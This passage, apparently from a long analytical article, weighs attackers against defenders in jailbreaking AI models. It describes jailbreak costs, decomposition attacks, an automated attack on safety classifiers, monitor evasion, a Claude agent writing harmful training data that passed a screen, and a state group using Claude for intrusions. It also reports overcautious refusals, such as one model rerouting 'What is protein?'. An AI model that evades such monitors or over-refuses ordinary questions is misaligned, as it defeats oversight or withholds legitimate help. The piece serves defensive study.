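Optimists see this as evidence that effort makes models harder to attack. Davies attributed most of the improvement to deliberate investment, such as classifiers built around the model and extra training, rather than to models simply becoming more intelligent. In a public competition that the Institute ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attack. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*,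 its December 2025 announcement of the Institute's first report on trends, the UK government acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable but wrote of "huge strides".

For a sceptic, the same figures mean that a determined team needs about one working day to break a well-defended model. The link with investment also implies that models won't automatically become better protected as they improve, and that subjects on which a company spends little will stay easy to attack. Davies was closer to the sceptics about the future. His team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improved, and he thought the field was a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries.

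Whether seven hours is a long time depends on how the provider responds during them. The Institute's figure is how long its specialists took. It excludes the time an outsider would spend replacing banned accounts, and it doesn't measure how long a jailbreak keeps working once someone starts using it.

### When software does the searching

If the best jailbreaks need human experts, the supply of experts limits the number of attacks. That limit has weakened since Rando and colleagues wrote. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, although automated attacks tend to raise many flags with the provider.

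In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its automated program would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Its researchers built the program to recombine components of known jailbreaks, then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models.

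It cost researchers $58 to break Grok 4.5 in every domain they tested, and $24 to break it in the cyber domain alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

The evidence again supports both sides. A gap of more than a hundredfold between models of the same period shows that good safeguards make a real difference. FAR.AI said that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other companies already defended against. But it also stressed that its figures describe an unskilled attacker. Expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. And $14,000 is within the budget of the novices in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, who could have almost $30,000 to spend.

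Attackers also benefit because some models are easier to break than others. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok. Strong safeguards on one model therefore protect the public only to the extent that models with weaker safeguards are less capable, or that the attacker gets caught while switching models.

AI agents, models that use tools and carry out many steps with little supervision, could make the search even easier. An agent could try an attack, study the refusal and revise the attack all night without a person present. But the provider can use agents too. It can run the same search before release, with full knowledge of the system and no risk of a ban, and train the safeguards on whatever it finds. Rando and colleagues complained that defenders lacked a good automatic way to generate strong attacks, so better tools for attackers also fill that gap for defenders.

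Cheaper search for both sides need not leave the balance where it was, however. Suppose that a safeguard has N weak points, all equally easy to find, and that each repair closes only one. The defender's search lands on a random weak point D times before release, sometimes on the same one twice, and closes whatever it finds. The attacker then makes A random finds of their own. The chance that at least one of these is still open is

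1 − (1 − (1 − 1/N)^D)^A

Here is what happens as search becomes 10 and then 100 times cheaper for both sides:

| Defender's finds (D) | Attacker's finds (A) | Attacker's chance with 1,000 weak points | Attacker's chance with 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.5% | nearly 100% |

With 1,000 weak points, cheaper search helps the attacker at first, because the attacker gets more tries while many weak points remain open. Later it helps the defender, who by then has closed almost all of them. With a million weak points, the defender is still far behind after 10,000 finds. These percentages are only illustrative, because real weak points are not equally easy to find and a repair can create new ones. But they suggest that the reply about defensive agents depends on whether jailbreaks come from a limited number of classes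 that a provider can close one by one. FAR.AI's results offer some support for the idea that the classes are limited, at least for the known techniques it tested. Davies's account of attackers who kept coming up with new approaches counts against it.

Cybersecurity experts expect a similar sequence with ordinary software. In June 2026 a witness said in written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that adversaries might have the initiative in the short term, even though defenders would use AI to harden their programs. The witness's reasons included slow patching and overworked security teams. Walsh told Cybernews that attackers were already using AI for hacking, and his advice was to "use agentic AI to fight agentic AI". Neither was talking about jailbreaks. A provider can repair a safeguard on its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything, which removes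 one cause of the delay. But a programmer can often confirm that a software bug is gone, while a provider that retrains a safeguard may block one version of an attack and leave similar ones open.

### Where the two cases part

The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions that evidence could at least partly settle:

- How many harmful answers does an attacker need? The optimists' main example requires hundreds. GAO's investigators may have needed only a few from ChatGPT, if OpenAI's count is right.
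- Does a failed attempt cost the attacker anything? If providers respond to refused requests as slowly as they did in GAO's tests, attackers can practise on the real system almost as freely as researchers once practised on image classifiers.
- Can a banned attacker simply return under another name, or move to a competitor with weaker safeguards?
- Do attacks run out? A provider that can close whole classes of jailbreak should benefit from automated search in the end. One that can only block individual wordings probably won't.
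- How much does the model's help add to what the attacker could find elsewhere? GAO did not measure this, and without it a successful jailbreak is hard to translate into a level of danger.

Whether attackers keep the advantage can differ between subjects and companies. A provider might be able to defend a biology model that has a few thousand vetted customers but be unable to stop someone from planning a cruder attack with a free chatbot.

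## What control over training gives the defender

Before customers send any requests, a provider can train the main model to refuse, train separate classifiers to check inputs and outputs, and train small detectors that read the main model's internal activity. (It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which matters most for open-weight models.) Outsiders see only the results, such as an answer, a refusal or a reply that breaks off, so they can't directly calculate the slopes that let the panda attack work with so little computation.

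Refusal training does little on its own against determined attackers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, replayed a sample of prompts that paid attackers had written for Anthropic. Claude gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of them without refusal training and about 14 percent with it. Adding a classifier that checks requests cut the figure to 2 percent, and adding another that checks answers cut it to 0.5 percent. Even the 16 percent is low, probably because many attackers had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Anthropic had also tried training the model on attacks that had worked, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

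### Written rules, synthetic examples and two checks

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's method for building the separate checks. The method starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and common medicines. Training on examples drawn from the permitted list made the classifiers more than 40 percent more robust, probably because they learned the boundary between permitted and forbidden content more precisely.

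A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers for every category. Software translates and paraphrases these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers train on the same content in many forms. Anthropic adds a pool of harmless conversations to reduce false alarms. It doesn't have to collect real conversations about weapons, and it can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and retraining.

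Two classifiers, themselves language models, learn from this material. One checks the request. The other follows the answer as the main model writes it and estimates, after each token (a word or part of a word), whether the complete answer will be harmful. During training its estimate after token t is

p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max σ(z_s), over all s ≤ t

Here z_t is the classifier's raw score at that token, and σ converts a score into a probability. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so the estimate gradually becomes the highest probability reached so far in the answer. This matches how the classifier is used, where one score above the provider's threshold ends the answer. The classifier also has to act early, because the provider can't take back what a customer has already read. In a test on 10,000 answers to attacks, the system cut off the harmful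 material too late in about 1.2 percent of cases.

### What the 2025 tests measured

The main results of Sharma and colleagues come from two systems. One was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a bug-bounty programme, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic explained the design to them and, after a first submission, told them which answers had passed. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

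None of the 113 reports met that standard. One seemed to, but it depended on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier triggered. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic, so no company could have sold it.

The other system, which Anthropic had tuned for everyday use, covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased computation by 23.7 percent. It stopped over 95 percent of a large set of machine-generated attacks, while the model's own refusals stopped 14 percent. But the paper reports no attempt by people to break this version, so its evidence of resistance to human attackers comes from the first system, which was too strict to use.

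A public demonstration in February 2025 partly filled this gap. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got detailed answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

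In some ways this contest was closer to the old image-classifier game than to a real service. Anthropic did not change the classifiers all week, and an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Participants also had little reason to fear a ban, since the company had invited them to attack. On the other hand, the 3,700 hours were the combined effort of all participants, and the winning team may have needed only a small part of that.

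### Reading the question and answer together

Further testing revealed attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless when read alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which the disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74 percent, to 49 percent in one case and 32 percent in the other. But the large gap between those two results suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced the model's performance less.

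Anthropic therefore replaced the two checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that produced it. This needed about 50 percent more computing than the old design. To save money, the company then built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of the traffic, the average cost is

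C = c₁ + f · c₂

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. Customers don't notice a false alarm at the first stage, because it sends traffic to the second classifier instead of causing a refusal, so the provider can set the first classifier to flag even slightly suspicious traffic.

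The final version makes the first stage almost free by using a detector that reads the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe, the simplest kind of detector, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p_t = σ(w · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the activations at token t, w is the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The main model already calculates the activations, so the probe adds only this sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on one mid-sized open-weight model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. Anthropic averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

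The probe passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic. With c₁ close to zero, the computing required falls to roughly an eighth, from 0.43 to about 0.055. Together with earlier savings from newer classifiers and more efficient software, this cut the system's computing to about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's. Anthropic estimates that the system now uses about 1 percent as much computing as the main model. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score combines the probe and the classifier in nearly equal parts, which works better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

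### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with paid attackers. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
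|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. A universal jailbreak was a single attack that got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But one attacker spent 30 hours and found an attack that got answers to six or seven of the eight, which might be enough for someone planning a real attack.

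The improvement in robustness is also less certain than the table suggests. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only about four high-risk attacks, so finding only one could be partly luck. Anthropic compares the 0.05 percent refusal rate, from a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025, but its later copy of the old design refused only 0.073 percent. The saving in computing is much clearer.

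Anthropic ran these tests, chose the questions and designed the grading. The participants were also not the strongest attackers available. Those in the paid programme found no jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that matched an unprotected model's detail on every question, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's automated technique is another reason not to treat paid participants' failure to find such a jailbreak as a limit on what attackers can do.

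### Can attackers fool the internal detectors?

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other safeguards, because an attacker who can trick a model into a harmful answer will find it much harder to control the activations behind that answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings shaped the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The selected probe, however, missed about 9 percent of plainly worded attacks and 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten to look innocent. A Gemini 2.5 Flash classifier that read the text itself missed 21 percent of the rewritten attacks. The paper concludes that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

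These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's. The Google probes read only the request, while Anthropic's keeps checking as the answer develops, which may expose a disguised request. Harmful requests are also harder to identify in hacking, since security staff ask many of the same questions as criminals. Still, the evidence that probes resist skilled attackers comes mostly from one company and from questions about weapons of mass destruction.

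The two companies reached similar conclusions about cost. Kramár and colleagues tested a system that used a probe and sent only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the price, though the margins of error were wide.

### Which attacker asymmetries this weakens

Attackers can hide among legitimate users partly because checking everyone is expensive and annoys customers. Cheap screening weakens this advantage. A system that flags one exchange in 2,000 stops few ordinary users. In Greenblatt and Shlegeris's calculation, specialists would review twice that share of traffic, but their example was a separate biology service, where harmless requests would set off many more alarms.

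Layers also make a single success worth less. An attack has to get past the model's refusals, the probe and, if the probe is suspicious, the second classifier, then do so again for the next question. Sharma and colleagues illustrated the effect with a project of 50 steps. They assumed that a person completes a step 95 percent of the time with fully detailed help and 50 percent of the time with half the detail. Based on their most successful participant, they supposed that an attacker gets full detail for 60 percent of the steps and half the detail for the others. The average chance of completing a step is then

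0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

If an attacker's chance of completing each step falls from 95 to 77 percent, the chance of completing all 50 steps of a project falls from about 8 percent to about two in a million. For a five-step project, it falls only from 77 to 27 percent. Sharma and colleagues offered this as an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes that one failed step ruins the project, but a real attacker could often notice the mistake and ask again.

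The attacker still moves last and can learn from refusals. Anthropic tells developers which of its classifiers blocked a request. This information helps an honest developer find out why a product has stopped working, but an attacker can also use it to learn which safeguard to work on.

### Narrow subjects and ambiguous requests

Classifiers of this kind cover only the subjects in their rules. Anthropic trained its 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers to let through requests about building an ordinary bomb, relying on the model's own refusals for those. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, two of its 2026 models, Anthropic lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced language models, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). The list does not include explosives, the subject of one of GAO's two scenarios.

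A classifier has to be switched on as well as trained. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not cover 133 million exchanges with contractors. Better training could not have prevented this failure or the software error in the bounty programme.

Ambiguous requests are a more basic problem. The low refusal rates partly hide it because they are averaged over traffic that is mostly unrelated to weapons. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons system wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test, but 26 percent from a much harder set. Google's selected probe flagged under 1 percent of ordinary coding requests, but 7 to 11 percent of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. These safeguards therefore most hinder experts, who have the most reason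 to ask such questions.

A provider can influence how many harmless requests its classifiers block. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that just after the June 2026 launch, the question "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model. The refusal rate measured on Sonnet 4.5 is therefore a poor guide to the rate on Fable 5.

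A false alarm does less harm if another model answers the request than if the request is refused. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic has Opus 5 answer it, because Opus 5 knows less that would help a malicious user. A student probably won't notice much difference, though a working biologist might.

Anthropic had also planned to give worse answers, without saying so, to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models. After protests it made the restriction visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Attackers learn less from hidden restrictions, but a legitimate user who triggers one by mistake gets bad answers and no explanation.

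### When customers do some of the training

A provider that offers fine-tuning gives customers some control over training. Fine-tuning changes the parameters that also produce the model's refusals, so examples that appear to teach a company's writing style could weaken those refusals. It might also change the activations that a probe was trained to interpret. A separate classifier is less exposed because the customer can't retrain it, but it may miss content that the customer has trained the model to express in an unfamiliar way.

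The provider can screen the customer's examples before training, but then it has to detect disguised harm in a dataset instead of a conversation. *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports on Anthropic research in which a Claude agent wrote harmful training data that passed a production-like screen in every run. A provider therefore has good reason to also test the finished model and keep checking its answers with classifiers that the customer cannot alter. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's restriction of fine-tuning to large corporate contracts would also help, because fewer people could attempt such an attack and they would be easier to identify.

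## What a provider can see across all its traffic

Constitutional Classifiers evaluate one exchange at a time, so they treat an attempt that succeeds after a hundred failures the same as one that succeeds immediately. The provider's logs contain those failures, though, and the provider can use them as evidence by evaluating each request together with earlier ones. This practice, called stateful monitoring, makes easy retries less of an advantage for attackers, because each retry adds evidence.

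Researchers first tried detecting attacks from patterns across queries with image classifiers. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier has to learn about it by sending many slightly altered copies of one picture and comparing the answers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed storing each customer's queries and looking for groups of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers have little reason to send. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng et al., 2023) reported that attackers who adapted to such detectors could evade them.

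Similarity is a weaker clue with text, since two versions of the same request may share almost no words. Two designs from 2025 instead run a classifier on each request and add up the results.

### Counting flags

The simplest version counts how often a classifier flags a user and ends the session when the count reaches a limit. *Gandalf the Red* (T. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied this defence with an online game in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. It is easy to tell whether an attack succeeded, because the player either gets the password or doesn't. The game produced a dataset of 279,000 attacks.

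Pfister and colleagues score a defence D on two measures. Security, Q, is the share of attackers who never succeed, and utility, R, is the share of ordinary users who finish a session without a block. The developer looks for the defence with the highest value of

V(D) = (1 − λ) · Q(D) + λ · R(D)

where λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the developer gives to ordinary users. Lowering T raises Q and reduces R. The paper concludes that adaptive defences such as this one are effective, as are combining several defences and restricting an application to a narrow purpose.

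The value of T matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless messages. An attacker needs one success, and a harmless user sends 100 messages. The attacker fails only if the classifier flags all of the first T attempts, which has probability 0.9^T.

| Flags allowed before the session ends (T) | Attackers stopped | Harmless users cut off |
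|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 63% |
| 3 | 73% | 8% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 35% | almost none |

With no limit on attempts, every attacker who keeps trying gets through, after ten attempts on average. A limit of five stops more than half of them and affects very few other people.

The limit is far more effective against someone who needs many answers. With T = 10, an attacker has a 65 percent chance of getting one answer before the session ends, but only about a four-in-a-million chance of getting ten. This assumes each answer takes a fresh attempt with the same odds, but an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it, and the flags may stop just as the serious misuse begins.

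The count also has to carry over between sessions, or the attacker can reset it by starting a new one. This requires account linkage, the ability to tell that several sessions or accounts belong to the same person.

### Recognising a task in pieces

Counting flagged requests doesn't help if each request looks harmless. In January 2025 an attacker set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that safety tests should cover openly harmful requests and also decomposition, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless.

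The attacker in the test has two models. One is a weak open-weight model that refuses nothing but lacks the knowledge to answer harmful questions. The other is a strong hosted model that has the knowledge but refuses those questions. The weak model splits a harmful question into innocent-looking parts, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers.

This needs questions that are too hard for the weak model and that a well-guarded model refuses, which are rare. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, plus some on cybersecurity. Asked directly, GPT-5 got 1.3 percent of the biology questions right, because it refused nearly all of them. The best ordinary jailbreak in the study raised its score to 18.7 percent, and decomposition raised it to 50.6 percent. Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than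 building a weapon, but the weak model alone did little better than guessing, so most of the improvement came from the hosted model.

Brown and colleagues then measured how well a monitor could spot these attacks. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the parts of split questions. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

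A user can defeat a monitor that reads only the most recent requests by sending enough ordinary requests to push the harmful ones out of view. Brown and colleagues instead keep the 30 most suspicious requests from each user's history (up to 400 requests in their tests) and ask a model to judge them together. The provider blocks the user if the model finds a pattern of misuse.

This raised the smaller classifier's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but a larger model, Llama-3-70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model seems better at working out what a set of requests has in common. Attackers who diluted their harmful requests with harmless ones could still considerably increase false alarms.

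The harmless users in the test also asked about hazardous biology, which most real customers never do, so the monitor's task was harder than it would be in deployment. But the classifier had trained on examples of the attack it would face, which made the task easier. A provider also can't work out from an AUC of 0.86 how many attackers the monitor would catch at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, which is roughly what a large service needs.

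### An attack that took 660,000 queries

The automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in February 2026 is a good argument for stateful monitoring. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes successful attacks on two of the strongest safeguards in use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that checks requests to GPT-5. AISI tested the attack with questions about biological misuse that it had not used to develop the attack, and graded the answers by whether they contained specific technical details.

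| Safeguard | Queries | Cost | Average score on harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | about $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with some basic prompting |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | about $210 | 75.6% |

The attack's only feedback was whether the classifier had blocked each query, so it had to trigger the classifier repeatedly. AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and it acknowledged that repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. The $330 therefore excludes the cost of bans, which could be a real attacker's largest expense.

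AISI doesn't say how many queries the classifiers flagged. If they flagged one in ten, the attack on Anthropic's system produced 66,000 flags, and a provider that bans an account after 100 flags would have forced the attacker to use 660 accounts. The attack might also noticeably raise the provider's daily flag count. A service that handles 10 million exchanges a day and flags 0.05 percent of them, the refusal rate Anthropic measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5, gets 5,000 flags a day. The attack would nearly triple that number if it took place within a week, but would add less than 4 percent if it were spread over a year, which the provider could easily miss unless it knew which accounts belonged together.

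AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not be enough, because the attack is a general way of searching for weaknesses and a provider can't remove it with a single repair. It recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. That seems right, but AISI doesn't report how well such monitoring works against this attack, or what would happen if the attack's designers adapted to the monitoring, as Feng and colleagues did with image classifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures specifically against the attack, and AISI is working with them on further tests.

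For now the attack also takes a lot of skill. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help.

Batch monitoring has the best chance of catching attackers while they are still searching for a jailbreak, before anyone has received harmful help. Using the finished jailbreak takes far fewer queries, but a monitor might still notice a customer who asks the same alarming question many times. Against Constitutional Classifiers, AISI got its best results by asking each question 50 times. Without the extra prompting, this raised the score from 25.5 to 39.9 percent.

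### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Most of what a monitor flags on a large service will be harmless, even if the monitor is good. At 10 million requests a day, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent sends 10,000 harmless requests to review every day. If the traffic also contains h harmful requests among b harmless ones, and the monitor flags a share p of the harmful and f of the harmless, then the share of flags that are real is

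hp / (hp + bf)

Suppose there are 100 harmful requests a day and the monitor catches 5 percent of them, the rate in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's calculation. Reviewers then get 5 real cases and 10,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 208 people working eight hours a day and, at $100 an hour, cost about $61 million a year. A large provider could afford that, but each reviewer would see a real case only about once every 42 working days, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare.

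Counting flags by customer instead of judging each request alone helps a great deal. Suppose the same traffic comes from a million customers who each send 300 requests a month, and one attacker sends 100 harmful requests in that month. The provider reviews a customer only after a certain number of that customer's requests have been flagged.

| Flags needed for a review | Harmless customers reviewed per month | Chance of reviewing the attacker |
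|---|---|---|
| 1 | 259,000 | 99.4% |
| 3 | 3,600 | 88% |
| 5 | 15 | 56% |

Requiring three flags reduces the number of harmless customers under review by a factor of about 70 and still catches the attacker most of the time. This works without a better monitor because false alarms are spread across a million people, while the attacker's flags accumulate on one customer.

In practice, false alarms cluster among certain customers. The safeguards tested by Anthropic and Google made far more mistakes on hard questions in chemistry and security than on ordinary traffic, so the same specialists would set them off repeatedly. If 1 percent of customers work in such fields and the monitor wrongly flags 2 percent of their requests, about 7,000 of them would reach five flags in a month, even though the overall false positive rate could still be 0.1 percent. More history doesn't show whether these customers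 are misusing the model, so the provider needs to know who they are and why they are asking.

### What Anthropic found in its own traffic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It groups the cases into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't representative of typical misuse and can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

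According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's leads came from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. For a separate study of cyberattacks, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators identified them. Neither the page nor the study shows how many cases a stateful monitor found without human help.

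Some of the cases would have been very hard to recognise from a single exchange. One company in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as entirely human. In two weeks in April 2026, these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing product, and according to Anthropic the deception was not visible within any single exchange. In another case, someone bought equipment for Russian customers in ways designed to evade European trade controls. The work consisted of routine price requests, tender documents and supplier searches.

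One of the biology cases began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, so a provider that relied on blocking alone might not have looked further. Anthropic investigated because the work was to take place at a military institute, and it discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in regions where the company doesn't offer its service.

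Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning that the same work could serve medicine or weapons.

Seeing more of a person's work doesn't always reveal their intent. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered toxins that cause paralysis. Anthropic knew a good deal about the project, including that it had state support. But it banned the account for using Claude from an unsupported region, which was much easier to establish than the researcher's intent. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer advanced help in biology only to vetted users.

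### How much damage comes before a ban

A record of past requests is useful only if the provider acts on it in time. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". The group used Claude for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. Claude's output sometimes included false results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check it.

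The group used decomposition, with software that gave Claude one technical task at a time, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Its members also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, which is how stateful monitoring should work. But the group had stayed unnoticed long enough to launch its campaign. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began or how many intrusions came before detection, so outsiders can't work out how much damage faster monitoring would have prevented.

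After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it and banned accounts as it identified them. Some bans may have come on the first day, but ten days is a long time for an attack this fast. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and get into a system, and two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. At the campaign's peak, the group sent several requests a second.

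This speed is a problem for the argument about repeated detection, because GTG-1002 could have sent 100 requests in under a minute, faster than human reviewers can check them. The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases also worked fast. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took about three hours to get from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested pausing accounts with many flagged requests, which would leave time for an investigation. But this would also interrupt legitimate customers, including the 7,000 specialists in the example above if five flags were enough for a pause. It might be more acceptable to pause accounts for behavior that few ordinary customers show, such as sending rapid requests that probe many outside systems. After the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic said it was working on early detection of autonomous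 attacks and on ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts.

In slower kinds of misuse, a late ban can still prevent most of the harm. The researcher planning bird-flu experiments with Claude was still at a very early stage when Anthropic discovered the project. In other cases, what the user built keeps working after the ban. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system runs on local computers with a different model, so the ban could stop only further development.

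### What the provider cannot see

The biggest gap in the evidence is misuse that no provider noticed. Anthropic can't compare the operations it caught with the ones it missed, so a rise in the number of cases could mean more misuse or better detection. Planting test attackers in real traffic, without telling the reviewers, would give a better estimate of how much misuse goes unnoticed. The GAO has run similar covert tests.

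Some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their exchanges. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't review past exchanges. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with such an agreement to hide its content. Its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service, which seems to be how Anthropic learned so much about it. When Anthropic published its findings, the platform's users were still reaching Claude through partners with these agreements.

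Resellers also make account records harder to interpret. One account in the biology cases belonged to a reseller that passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. One of those customers had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. A monitor that treats such an account as one person may overlook the most worrying customer's requests because they are mixed with everyone else's.

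Stolen keys are worse, because the attacker's requests appear in a real business's usage history. A key is the secret code a customer's software uses to identify itself to the provider. In spring 2026, one activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media, switching between keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

Good safeguards can also push misuse to other providers, where the first provider can't see it. The developers of the chikungunya platform set it up to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies, and wrote a test that failed if a question Claude would normally refuse still reached Claude. Anthropic would then see only the harmless part of a project, while another provider saw the rest without its context. Companies can partly address this by sharing findings, as Anthropic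 says it did here.

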